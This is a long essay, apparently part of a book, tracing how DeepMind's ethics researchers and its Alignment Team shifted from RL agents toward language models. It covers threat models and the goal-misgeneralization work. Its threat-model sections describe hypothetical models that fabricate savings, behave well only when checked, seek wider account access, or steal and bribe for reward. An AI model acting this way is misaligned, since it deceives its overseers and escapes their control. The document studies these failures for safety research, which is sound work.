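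Gabriel asked which principles people could agree on. His colleagues Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac, with Marie-Therese Png of Oxford, were more concerned with who gets to take part. Their 2020 paper, *Decolonial AI*, based its argument on coloniality, the patterns of power that survived the end of colonial rule. They thought AI was following some of these patterns, so people who knew the history could foresee harms.

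They found examples in automated policing and welfare decisions, low-paid data labelling, the testing of unfinished systems, international rule-making and development projects. For testing, they described how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data-protection law was weaker there than in Britain. They presented both as trials for later use in American and British elections. This fits the Nigerian case, but the Kenyan vote came after the American election of 2016, so it can't have been a trial for that one.

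Mohamed and colleagues discuss an algorithm that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It estimated need from past spending, and because less had been spent on African-American patients than on others who were equally ill, it selected them less often. A safety researcher would recognise a specification problem, because the designers wanted to measure need and measured cost instead. Mohamed and colleagues looked at an earlier decision by the buyers, who had put value for money ahead of reducing inequality. Replacing the measure would fix this algorithm, but changing who has a say in choosing measures might also prevent similar mistakes.

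They described technical safety in the specification terms that DeepMind's own safety researchers used, and asked for discussion of "social safety" alongside it. They complained that the Asilomar principles of 2017, an early set of guidelines for AI, had concentrated on autonomous weapons and AGI and had not dealt with whose values AI would represent or who would bear the risks.

The remedies Mohamed and colleagues propose vary in how practical they are. The most practical is "reverse tutelage", in which the people with power learn from the people affected. In their example, users exposed the failings of a tool that scores the toxicity of comments, and its developers documented and fixed them. It is much harder to see how a research team would put the "politics of friendship" into practice. The paper's evidence is a set of chosen cases, and Mohamed and colleagues did not test whether colonial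 history predicts harm better than low wages or weak laws do. They could plausibly answer that low wages and weak laws are part of colonialism's legacy, but that would make the theory harder to test.

### A catalogue of 21 risks

In autumn 2020, a few months after GPT-3 appeared, the ethics researchers began a study of language models. The result came out in December 2021, the same month as DeepMind's paper on Gopher. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, collected risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, race and gender, from civil-society groups and from news reports, and added some from their own experience. They sorted 21 risks into six areas:

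- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity (four risks)
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data (three)
- misinformation (three)
- malicious uses (four)
- harms from talking to a system that seems human (three)
- effects on jobs, access and the environment (four)

For most of the risks, they wrote a short invented exchange, explained how the harm arises, gave real examples and discussed complications. They labelled each risk "observed" if it had already happened and "anticipated" if it needed more study.

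Language models can leak private information. In the invented exchange, a user asks for the address and phone number of a named woman who works at Facebook, and the model supplies her home address. The model can do this because its training text came from the web, where somebody else may have posted her details. Training rewards accurate prediction, which sometimes means reproducing a memorised passage.

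This risk is labelled "observed". A South Korean chatbot, Lee Luda, had given out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, which led to a class-action lawsuit. Other researchers had estimated that at least 0.1% of the text they sampled from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, was copied word for word from its training data, and larger models memorise more of their data. Some of the copied text identified people, and nobody had to trick the model into producing it.

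Weidinger and colleagues then considered how developers could intervene. Developers can remove private details from the data, although this may be impractical with text scraped from the whole web. They can also use differential privacy, a training method that limits how much the model can learn from any single record, or restrict who uses the model and for what. Weidinger and colleagues classed a related risk, that a model might correctly infer a secret that appears nowhere in its data, as only "anticipated".

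The catalogue doesn't estimate how often each harm occurs or how severe it is. A harm counts as "observed" whether it happened once or happens every minute, so a developer can't use the list to decide what to fix first. Developers also need these estimates to weigh tradeoffs, because reducing one harm can worsen another. Filters against toxic language wrongly flag African-American English more often than other English, and a model that refuses to discuss the Holocaust avoids some hateful text but also hides history.

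Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged most of the paper's limits. They did not weigh benefits, and they left out harms from training, including the working conditions of people who label data. Those conditions had been one of the main examples in *Decolonial AI*, which Isaac also co-wrote. The paper also excluded risks that depended on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away.

### Where the ethics and safety researchers met and parted

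Irving, Uesato and Kenton, all safety researchers, were among the catalogue's 23 authors, and Gabriel and Weidinger had helped to write the safety researchers' paper on language agents earlier that year. The two groups' work overlapped most on manipulation. The catalogue cites an experiment in which two RL agents negotiating in ordinary language learned to deceive each other without being designed to, and it gives this as a reason to expect that chatbots could learn to deceive too.

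But Irving had come to language models because of his interest in supervision, whereas Weidinger and her colleagues wanted to know whom the models would hurt. In the example of the leaked address, the user would rate the answer highly because it gave the address they asked for, and a judge who checked it would find it true. Better supervision helps here only if someone has first told the judge to consider harm to the woman who lives there.

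The ethics researchers wrote about RL agents but do not seem to have trained any. Gabriel's 2020 paper used RL as its main example of how developers might build advanced AI, and his worry about utilitarianism applies to game-playing agents at least as much as to chatbots. But the paper was a philosophical argument. The harms his colleagues documented came from predictive software and language models, because companies and governments were already using those systems.

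When Gabriel joined DeepMind, people who worried about AI were divided into two camps, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind* (2026). The AI safety camp feared a future superintelligence, while the AI ethics camp worked on harms such as biased facial recognition.

The argument for putting present harms first is that they are certain, they fall mostly on people with little power to object, and researchers can check whether a remedy works. The opposing argument is that a catastrophe may leave nobody able to correct the mistake, so work to prevent it has to start before there is evidence of it, and a list of visible harms is bound to leave it out.

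The disagreement depends partly on timing. Counted from 2017, Suleyman's range of 10 to 30 years begins in 2027, though at the time a problem that far away could sound like one for the next generation. The disagreement also depends on whether the same work serves both purposes. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) treated fairer algorithms and AI safety as parts of one problem. It argued that alignment researchers, who mostly imagined one person with one agent, also had to think about whole societies.

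Advocates of starting from present harms were right that this work sometimes also helps with long-term safety. The hospital algorithm and the robot arm that flipped a Lego block failed in the same way, since both did well on a measure that left out what people wanted. But deleting addresses from training data doesn't protect against a system that deceives its overseers, and debate between two models doesn't raise the pay of the people who label their data, so a lab with a limited budget still has to choose between the two kinds of work.

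### Could a company's own ethicists be independent?

In 2017, Quartz complained that large technology companies had spent a year making a show of their ethics and had produced little of value. Critics got a much stronger example in 2020, when Google managers objected to a paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team. The paper had already passed internal review. The managers gave her a week to act, and she soon left in a dispute over whether Google had fired her.

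DeepMind's researchers could point to publications that were critical of technology companies, including Google. Weidinger and colleagues repeatedly cited the paper that Google's managers had objected to, and they reported hurtful stereotypes in BERT, a Google model. Mohamed and colleagues wrote that technology corporations could be described as "metropoles of technological power", the modern counterparts of colonial capitals. Two of the three worked for such a corporation, though they added that the views were their own. Gabriel raised the problem of companies writing their own ethical codes.

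This is good evidence that they could criticise the industry, including Google, but weaker evidence that they could criticise a DeepMind product before its release. Outsiders also cannot know which papers nobody tried to write. Independence matters less for published research, which anyone can check, than for project reviews, which happened in private. DeepMind's bid for independent governance, which might have protected both, failed in 2021.

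Another defence is that insiders have influence. The Next Web reports that Google trains its models not to pretend to be people partly because of Gabriel's work. An outside critic would have found that hard to achieve. Helen King, who sets DeepMind's strategy for responsible AI, has compared the job to making a knife. The maker can't control how people use it, but can cover the blade and warn them. The comparison understates the company's power, because Google runs its models on its own computers and can change or withdraw them at any time, which a knife-maker can't do after a sale.

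### What became of the group

By late 2024 Google DeepMind had a team named after Gabriel's subject, the Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team (HEART). The job advertisement *Research Scientist, Humanity, Ethics and Alignment* describes it as part of the company's responsibility research. The team worked with safety and policy teams on value alignment, advanced assistants and AI agents. These agents were mostly language models that could act, so the ethics researchers moved from language models to agents, while DeepMind as a whole had moved from agents to language models.

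Their largest work on the subject was *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a 267-page report by Gabriel and his colleagues. They counted biased systems in policing, mortgage lending and healthcare as existing value misalignment. They also extended Gabriel's 2020 argument by treating alignment as a relationship between the AI system, its user, its developer and society. An assistant that flatters its user fails even if the user is delighted. Gabriel calls such flattery "social reward hacking", borrowing the safety researchers' term for an agent that games its reward.

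The group's place in the company has been less stable. In April 2024 Google moved the responsible-AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to where it builds its models, according to its *Building for our AI future* (2024). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Google decided to move a responsibility team of about 90 from DeepMind to the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* (2026) adds that they feared losing access. It is unclear whether HEART was part of the move.

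## How the Alignment Team moved towards large models

The Alignment Team had already moved in the opposite direction, from agents towards language models, mostly between 2021 and early 2023. In the May 2022 hiring notice, Shah and Irving listed team members' published work and current projects.

### Two lists from May 2022

The team's published work was mostly about agents, including causal influence diagrams, decoupled approval, the extra reward for avoiding side effects, the ReQueST method and the collection of specification-gaming cases. The rest was more philosophical. Team members had used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, to think about what an agent is. They had also related specification problems to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

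The seven current projects looked different, and three of them involved no particular system. In those three, team members were working out how a catastrophe might follow if AI became so sophisticated that people could judge only its results and not its reasoning, weighing arguments about how hard alignment is, and comparing ways of dividing the problem into parts. The other four were experiments. One demonstrated failures of "inner alignment", such as goal misgeneralization, and another studied grokking, in which a network's performance improves suddenly late in training. The third developed tools for understanding how large language models work, and the fourth tested process-based feedback, which rewards a system's reasoning and not just its result.

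Only two of the seven clearly led to language models, so by May 2022 the team had moved away from RL agents more than it had moved towards large models. Shah and Irving described only "some movement away from previous research topics" over the previous year. The lists are imperfect evidence because they were meant to show variety. The older one also covered only work led by current members, which excluded projects led by people who had left, such as Leike.

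### Why the type of system was secondary

The team required researchers to explain how each project would reduce existential risk, but the rule didn't specify agents or language models. A researcher could study grokking in a tiny network if there was good reason to think the result would matter for AGI. Grokking met this condition because, if large models can also gain abilities suddenly, developers need to anticipate it.

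The rule made the team's work depend on its forecasts. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, an undated set of slides, Shah split a threat model into a development model, which explains how people will build AGI, and a risk model, which explains how that AGI leads to catastrophe. He thought researchers need the risk model to find solutions and the development model to make sure those solutions apply to real systems. Both had to describe the same kind of AGI, and he didn't think anyone yet had compelling examples.

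Decoupled approval needs only a policy that can propose two actions and a supervisor who can judge one of them, so it could in principle carry over from a simulated room to a chatbot. A penalty for pushing a box into a corner is harder to translate. If researchers come to expect AGI to grow out of language models, their justification for working on decoupled approval still holds, but they need a new one for working on the penalty.

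In a November 2021 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, Shah said the biggest recent trend in alignment research was the attention to large language models. He dated it to late 2020 and attributed it mainly to GPT-3. He said developers could now train one large model and then adapt it to particular tasks. This gave alignment researchers "a concrete story and path that leads to AGI", against which they could test previously abstract arguments.

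Large models also changed the problem. Much of the earlier research was about how to teach an AI system a fuzzy task for which nobody can write a reward. Large models already had much of the knowledge such tasks require but didn't use it as people wanted. One way to change this was to train them on human comparisons, a method that researchers had developed on agents.

Asked what the DeepMind safety team was working on, Shah said "No one thing." He was looking for examples of inner alignment failure in actual systems and trying to make the arguments about risk more precise. He thought this had become more useful because large neural networks had persuaded more machine-learning researchers that AGI was possible.

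### The survey on AGI ruin

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published 43 numbered reasons to expect that AGI would kill everyone. Eight members of the Alignment Team went through all of them, and Krakovna published their opinions on 12 August.

Respondents rated each argument on a scale from "agree" through "unclear" to "disagree", and could add comments. The results were anonymous. Each row of the published tables is sorted from the most to the least favourable answer, so a column doesn't represent one person, and readers can't tell whether the people who accepted one argument also accepted the next. Some respondents rated Yudkowsky's full text and others a one- or two-sentence summary.

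Krakovna listed nine arguments with the most agreement, four with the most disagreement and sixteen that divided the team. The other fourteen fell into none of these groups.

| Group | Number of arguments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 9 | Human ability is not a ceiling for AI; an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over; training on the right objective doesn't guarantee that a system pursues it |
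| Most disagreement | 4 | Someone must perform a "pivotal act"; surviving worlds would already have a plan |
| Most divided | 16 | The world can't cooperate to avoid AGI; capabilities will generalise further than alignment; AI will think in alien concepts |

A pivotal act is a drastic step, taken by a small group with its own AGI, that stops everyone else from building an unaligned one. The respondents agreed that somebody has to end the period of acute danger but mostly rejected this method. One wrote that most people in the world would support *not* building a very ambitious AGI, so the work was to help them get their way. Of the four who commented on whether countries and companies could agree to hold back, three were unsure and one mostly disagreed with Yudkowsky's claim that it was impossible.

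The grouping sometimes makes agreement look stronger than it was. One respondent thought the claim about objectives, from the most-agreed group, was more false than true as stated, because training on an objective usually does push a system towards it. Krakovna acknowledged a larger problem, which was that people often accepted an argument but thought it mattered less than Yudkowsky did. The single scale did not separate these two opinions, and she wished she had asked for two scores.

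One of the arguments that divided the team was about language models. Yudkowsky held that a system imitating human text can be powerful enough to matter only if it develops an inner intelligence that isn't imitating anyone. One respondent mostly agreed but found the argument misleading, because typical alignment plans don't rely on a model imitating human thought. Another said it depended on definitions.

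Respondents also disagreed about small experiments. Yudkowsky argued that many of superintelligence's problems won't appear in weaker systems. One respondent, who was unsure about this claim, answered that researchers can deliberately look for these problems in weaker systems, and gave reward tampering and goal misgeneralization as examples.

The comments also show why interpretability appealed to the team. Yudkowsky wrote that discovering that a medium-strength system plans to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger system without such plans. Respondents mostly agreed, but one said that finding this in an existing prototype would completely change the debate in laboratories and governments. After publication, a reader objected that AI systems would surely have alien concepts, and a respondent replied that much of what GPT-3 does could probably be put into terms people understand.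 Even a system with many alien concepts might also have an ordinary concept of deceiving its designers, which interpretability tools might find.

Krakovna drew a list of possible priorities from the survey, including process-based feedback, interpretability, better monitoring of capabilities and work on cooperation between developers. In a later comment she said the team was working on basically all of them. She also said that the best language models had turned out "surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of capability", meaning that they rarely chose actions for their long-run results. For that reason, she still expected them to be one of the safest routes to AGI. This is a safety reason to prefer language models to agents trained from scratch on reward, but she gave it after the team had changed direction.

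### A shared threat model

On the day the survey came out, Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and Phuong also published the first of two posts on the "sharp left turn", a scenario described by Nate Soares of MIRI. Krakovna said that team members had interpreted it differently, and that if it was likely enough, it should redirect their research. The four researchers split the scenario into three claims: an AI system's capabilities jump suddenly, the alignment techniques that had worked on it stop working, and people can't intervene in time. They found that Soares had relied on an analogy with human evolution and had not described how the scenario would happen in a machine-learning system.

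*Clarifying AI X-risk*, which the Alignment Team published on 1 November 2022 with a long literature review, sorted the field's existing threat models by technical cause and by the path from there to catastrophe. The cause could be specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or a mixture of the two. The path could run through many AI systems interacting badly or through a single kind of system that seeks power. The team's consensus threat model combined both causes with the power-seeking path.

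A company might tune a language model to run its purchasing, using staff ratings of its reports. If the staff reward reports that show large savings, including some savings the model made up, that is specification gaming. Throughout training, winning the finance office's approval has also meant serving the company well, so the model may have learned to pursue approval for its own sake, which is goal misgeneralization. A model that plans well enough could work out that wider access to the accounts helps with almost any goal, and that the staff would retrain it if they understood what it was doing. It would then behave well wherever it expected to be checked. Interpretability tools might be too weak to reveal this, and managers might treat the first odd payment as a bug.

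The group expected this kind of planning to arise mainly during RLHF rather than while the model learned to predict text, because RLHF tends to make a model more goal-directed and its tasks reward planning more. The group therefore saw training by reward, which its researchers had long studied, as the most dangerous stage in making a language model. DeepMind's safety researchers had also developed the ideas behind both technical causes in the group's scheme largely through work on RL agents.

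This was their view of how a catastrophe would most probably happen if one did, and they said they were uncertain how likely one was. Krakovna put the team's estimate of doom between 10% and 50%. Shah had told the Future of Life Institute in 2021 that the arguments showed AI risk to be plausible, not probable. He pointed out that most of the arguments assumed a system that ruthlessly maximises an objective, while humans came out of a comparable process and mostly don't behave like that. He still thought the work was clearly worth doing, just as it would be foolish to touch a pan on a lit stove merely because nobody had proved it was hot. He seems to have kept this view, since he told the interviewer Wiblin in December 2025 that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely.

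### Rewarding the steps or the answer

Process-based feedback is the clearest case of a question passing from agents to language models. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared rewarding each step of a solution with rewarding only the final answer. Uesato and Kumar, two of its three joint first authors, had worked on decoupled approval in 2020. Irving was also an author, and by March 2023 Krakovna and Shah were listing process-based feedback under his Scalable Alignment Team rather than the Alignment Team. This fits the idea that the Alignment Team generated approaches and the Scalable Alignment Team scaled them.

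The paper's argument about tampering comes from the agent research. An assistant rewarded for a user's total satisfaction can gain by changing the user's tastes. If the user rates each action separately, later ratings don't affect the reward for the action that changed those tastes. Uesato and colleagues called decoupled approval a particularly pure version of process-based feedback.

The experiment used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers treated the model as a policy, as they would an RL agent. The observation was the problem and the steps written so far, and the action was the next step.

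For outcome-based training, the researchers gave the model five worked examples, had it generate 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on those that reached the right answer. They repeated this for several rounds. For process-based training, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people. They also trained two kinds of reward model. One was trained on whether each solution ended in the right answer. The other was trained on 1,560 of the model's solutions, after people had marked the first major mistake in each. The researchers used these reward models to choose the best of 96 answers, to supply the reward for further training, or both.

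They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step. The second number matters for safety because checking only the answer can't catch these errors.

| How the model learned | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own solutions with right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated people's solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
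| As in row 1, with an answer-trained reward model choosing the best solution | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| As in row 2, with an answer-trained reward model choosing the best solution | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated people's solutions, then RL with the answer-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitated people's solutions, then RL with the step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Outcome-based training and imitation produced almost equally accurate final answers, although outcome-based training needed only a few tokens of human-supplied answer per problem and imitation needed hundreds. But outcome-based training produced worse reasoning. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses two on each of three daily outings. The outcome-trained model got from 6 to the correct answer, 12, by writing that "there are 2 days in a day", which would mislead a pupil who read the explanation.

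Surprisingly, the step-by-step judgements of the reward model trained only on final answers agreed more often with human marks for each step (85%) than with the labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step was easier for the network than working out the answer internally to check it. In effect, the model had learned to judge the process despite being trained on outcomes. Reward model scores also gave a usable measure of confidence. One version cut its wrong final answers from 14.1% to 2.7% by refusing the 30% of questions where the step-trained reward model gave the lowest scores.

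The experiment provides little evidence about tampering, the concern that prompted the question. School mathematics problems don't involve a user's tastes, and wrong reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding answers teaches good reasoning with little extra effort. Uesato and colleagues noted that this should no longer hold where a model can earn more reward through manipulation. The measurements of wrong steps were also noisy. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if both raters had to agree that a step was wrong, and 31.7% if one rater were enough. Written steps also don't have to match the computation inside the network, so correct steps are not proof of sound reasoning.

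Process-based feedback is also harder to give in some fields than on a mathematics benchmark, because somebody has to understand each decision to reward it. An engineer can reward a system that designs computer chips for low power use without knowing how to lay out a chip, but rewarding each design decision requires that knowledge. Uesato and colleagues concluded that people would need help to understand more, possibly through debate, which was the Scalable Alignment Team's project.

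### Agent theory continued

Everitt's causal research did not turn into language-model research. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, August 2022) addressed a weakness in influence diagrams, which require the person drawing them to decide in advance what counts as an agent. The paper proposed that a system counts as an agent if it would choose differently if its choices had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

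Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of going the way it chooses and otherwise slips the other way. Choosing right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If the cheese is then moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this and starts choosing left, its choice depended on what the choice would achieve.

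Another test separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, which shows that position was only a means. Kenton and colleagues turned these tests into an algorithm and proved that, under certain assumptions, it recovers the correct diagram from experiments.

Under this definition, reinforcement-learning training is an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy is generally not an agent, because its parameters are frozen and it would keep acting the same way. Kenton and colleagues accepted this odd-sounding result and concluded that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. A language model is harder to classify. Although its parameters are also frozen, it can act differently when its prompt describes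 a change in circumstances, much as a person would.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) built on the idea but criticised the method. The algorithm finds an agent when the diagram includes extra variables for how each part of the system works, but not when a modeller draws essentially the same system without them. It also gives a yes-or-no answer, though a measure of degree seems more natural.

### The strategy statement of March 2023

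On 7 March 2023 Krakovna and Shah published slides on the team's approach. They expected AGI to come from scaled-up foundation models tuned with RLHF, with few further fundamental innovations. A foundation model is a large network trained on a broad range of data before it is tuned for a particular task. They thought the resulting AGI would plausibly pursue goals coherently in new situations and understand its own position, for example that it was a program in training.

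The Alignment Team planned to steer training towards aligned models by catching where it starts to go wrong, such as when deception earns reward. In June 2022, Krakovna had already divided alignment work into components and enablers. Components are parts of an aligned system, such as debate and process-based feedback. Enablers, such as interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, help people see what a system is doing or could do. The Scalable Alignment Team mostly built components, while the Alignment Team and the governance group mostly worked on enablers. The Alignment Team's listed projects now included capability evaluations, interpretability, goal misgeneralization and Everitt's causal work, and only the causal work was still mainly a theory of agents.

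Krakovna and Shah noted that their views differed a little from the survey because they represented the plan rather than the average respondent. The differences were mostly on arguments that had divided the team. Respondents had split on whether the world could cooperate to avoid or slow down AGI, and the plan assumed that it could. They had also split on whether capabilities would generalise further than alignment, which Krakovna and Shah now thought possible. The plan was consistent with the survey on pivotal acts.

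DeepMind's Alignment Team considered the components of its approach similar to OpenAI's, since both labs were building better supervision on top of RLHF. The team was less confident than OpenAI that these components would work by default, so it relied more on interpretability and capability tests. OpenAI also planned to use AI models to do alignment research. DeepMind's team gave this less weight and expected other people to build the tools.

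Readers welcomed the slides, but one complained, fairly it seems, that the plan was vague in places and that "mitigating goal misgeneralization" was more like the name of a problem than a piece of research. Another asked what would stop an aligned model from becoming misaligned. The reply was that an aligned model would want to keep its goals but would need people's help to apply them correctly in new situations. Most of the difficulty lies in providing that help.

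The liveliest argument was over the claim that the game was "skewed in our favour", because developers can restart training, choose the data and examine the model's beliefs. A reader answered that the model has to win only once. A defender of the plan replied that people might also need to succeed only once, if they could build an aligned system strong enough to end the danger, but he thought it more likely that there would be many AI systems, none of which could take over alone. Krakovna and Shah later changed the title, which had called the slides the team's strategy, because readers had assumed the slides covered everything the team had thought about.

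### What explains the change

Speaking about researchers in general, Shah told the Future of Life Institute that GPT-3 was the main reason for the turn to language models. He saw the same shift in ordinary machine-learning research, where people had noticed the economic value of these systems. But nobody on the team seems to have said publicly that GPT-3 changed a particular DeepMind project.

DeepMind's own language models made some of the new work possible. The mathematics experiment ran on one, and the hiring notice mentioned a few Alignment Team projects on the largest models. Shah was following them too. He summarised the Gopher paper in a newsletter issue on DeepMind's recent results, released as an episode of the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* in July 2022. But Gopher became public only in December 2021, more than a year after GPT-3, and most of the Alignment Team's projects didn't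 need it. Gopher probably affected which experiments the team could run more than what the team believed.

In March 2023, the team stated where it believed AGI would come from. It is an inference that this belief had changed, because the earlier agent papers contain no comparable forecast, and in 2019 Everitt and his co-authors left open whether RL could scale safely. The inference is still a good one, because the team had to justify each project by its effect on AGI and so had to reconsider its projects when its view of AGI changed. Shah's 2021 interview also dates the new view to just before the lists diverged.

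New staff are the weakest explanation for the move towards large models. Shah's arrival in late 2020 fits the timing, and he cared a great deal about threat models, but many of the people who did the new work had also done the earlier work. Krakovna had worked on side effects before she wrote about the sharp left turn. In 2020 Kumar had built movable blocks for agents to tamper with, and he spent part of 2022 on the mathematics paper.

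## Do failures found in small agents appear in language models?

The researchers who moved from agents to language models assumed that what they had learned from agents would still apply. Whether it does is the main factual question behind the division of work. If small agents and language models fail in the same ways, a cheap experiment in a simulated room can replace an expensive one on a model like Gopher.

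### What each group expected

The agent researchers had traced the agents' failures to training by reward. Leike and colleagues thought an algorithm that failed in a gridworld was unlikely to behave safely in more complicated environments, and Krakovna and colleagues expected stronger learners to find more loopholes in a faulty reward. By that reasoning, a language model should start to game its objective once it is trained by reward, and more of that training should make the problem worse.

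The language researchers expected some of the same failures. Kenton, Irving and their colleagues wrote in 2021 that a system that only produces text could game its objective and deceive people. But Irving's team was most worried about answers that mislead a human judge, which an apple-collecting agent could not produce, so it tested its methods on the strongest models available. Neither group seems to have published a forecast precise enough to check, so their choice of experiments is the best guide to what they believed.

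In October 2022 the Alignment Team published *Goal Misgeneralization*, which covered both reinforcement-learning agents and language models. It built on experiments done mostly outside DeepMind.

### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

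The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned points only by reaching the coin. But in training, going right earned the same points as seeking the coin, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The group (six researchers, of whom only Laurent Orseau worked at DeepMind) found similar behaviour in mazes. One agent learned to reach a yellow line. When the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour and not the shape. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

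In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for the coin much more often. Varying the cheese's position during training helped less in a maze where the agent had learned to head for the top right corner instead of the cheese. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the second is that it is following a fixed rule without a goal. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the true reward and its path is more probable under the first explanation than the second. This definition needs a reward function, so it applies only to reinforcement learning.

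### The definition

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover language models, so they started from machine learning in general. Training searches a family of functions for one that scores well on the training data. Two settings of a network's parameters can both score well there but behave differently on new data. The training data doesn't distinguish between them, so which one training produces depends on chance and on which solutions the network learns most readily.

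They then defined two terms. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training it from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if what it does, without any tuning, amounts to doing that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when three things are true in the new setting:

1. The model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires.
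2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The definition doesn't require the model to want anything or to represent a goal internally. Shah and colleagues called their account of capability provisional.

Shah and colleagues' main example was an agent that other researchers had built to study learning by imitation. In a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, it had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, earning reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could see its reward falling, so in principle it had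 the information it needed to stop.

They also flipped the original agent's observations vertically. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is ordinary incompetence. The table lists these two failures alongside the robot arm that turned over a Lego block, an example from Krakovna and colleagues' collection.

| Failure | Feedback in training | Behaviour | Example |
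|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Wrong, because it rewards something the designers didn't want | Competent, and earns the reward | The arm flips the block instead of stacking it |
| Goal misgeneralization | Correct, but it fits more than one goal | Competent in a new situation, at the wrong goal | The agent follows a misleading partner |
| Incompetence | Correct | Incoherent in a new situation | The agent gets stuck when its view is upside down |

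The distinction is clear in theory but can be hard to apply to a real language model. When somebody asked OpenAI's instruction-following model how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspected that it had trained mostly on innocent questions, where "give an informative answer" and "be helpful without doing harm" lead to the same response. That would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its contractors to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was wrong. One of the model's creators guessed that the contractors had been inconsistent. Shah and colleagues listed the case only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization.

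### Two gridworlds and Gopher

In one of the paper's gridworlds, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy a monster on contact but earn nothing. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always present and shields are worth collecting. When they ran it for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields, and it picked up fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the world without monsters, and it behaved correctly.

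The other gridworld had no separate test phase, and the agent's own actions changed its situation. The agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement earned more, so the reward did not distinguish chopping as fast as possible from chopping sustainably. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably.

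The language-model case used Gopher, without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave it a prompt containing ten example dialogues in which a user asks for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as $x + y - 3$, and the computer asks for each unknown before answering. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, however, it replied "What's 6?", and after the user said 6, it answered 8. The instruction was correct, since the prompt had told Gopher to give the value once it knew all the variables. Its behaviour instead fitted the goal of asking the user at least one question before answering.

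Shah and colleagues deliberately studied both kinds of system. They counted a large language model without any RL among the new settings in which they had shown the failure, and they thanked Irving, among others, for comments. The paper is good evidence that the failure can occur in both kinds of system, but they admitted that it is weak evidence of how often it does, because they had designed many of the cases to produce it. The gridworlds and the arithmetic dialogue were among the designed cases. The agent with the misleading partner, which they found by accident, is more informative, and so is the grocery answer if it counts as an example of the failure.

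They also described a future language model they feared, in a story they called speculative and unlikely to happen as written. A company trains a coding model on programmers' comparisons of its work, and the programmers merge the good code into their projects. The model learns to pursue clicks on the "merge" button. At first the best way to get clicks is to write useful code, but once the model understands its situation, it finds that stealing money and bribing people works better.

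### Is this only poor generalization under a new name?

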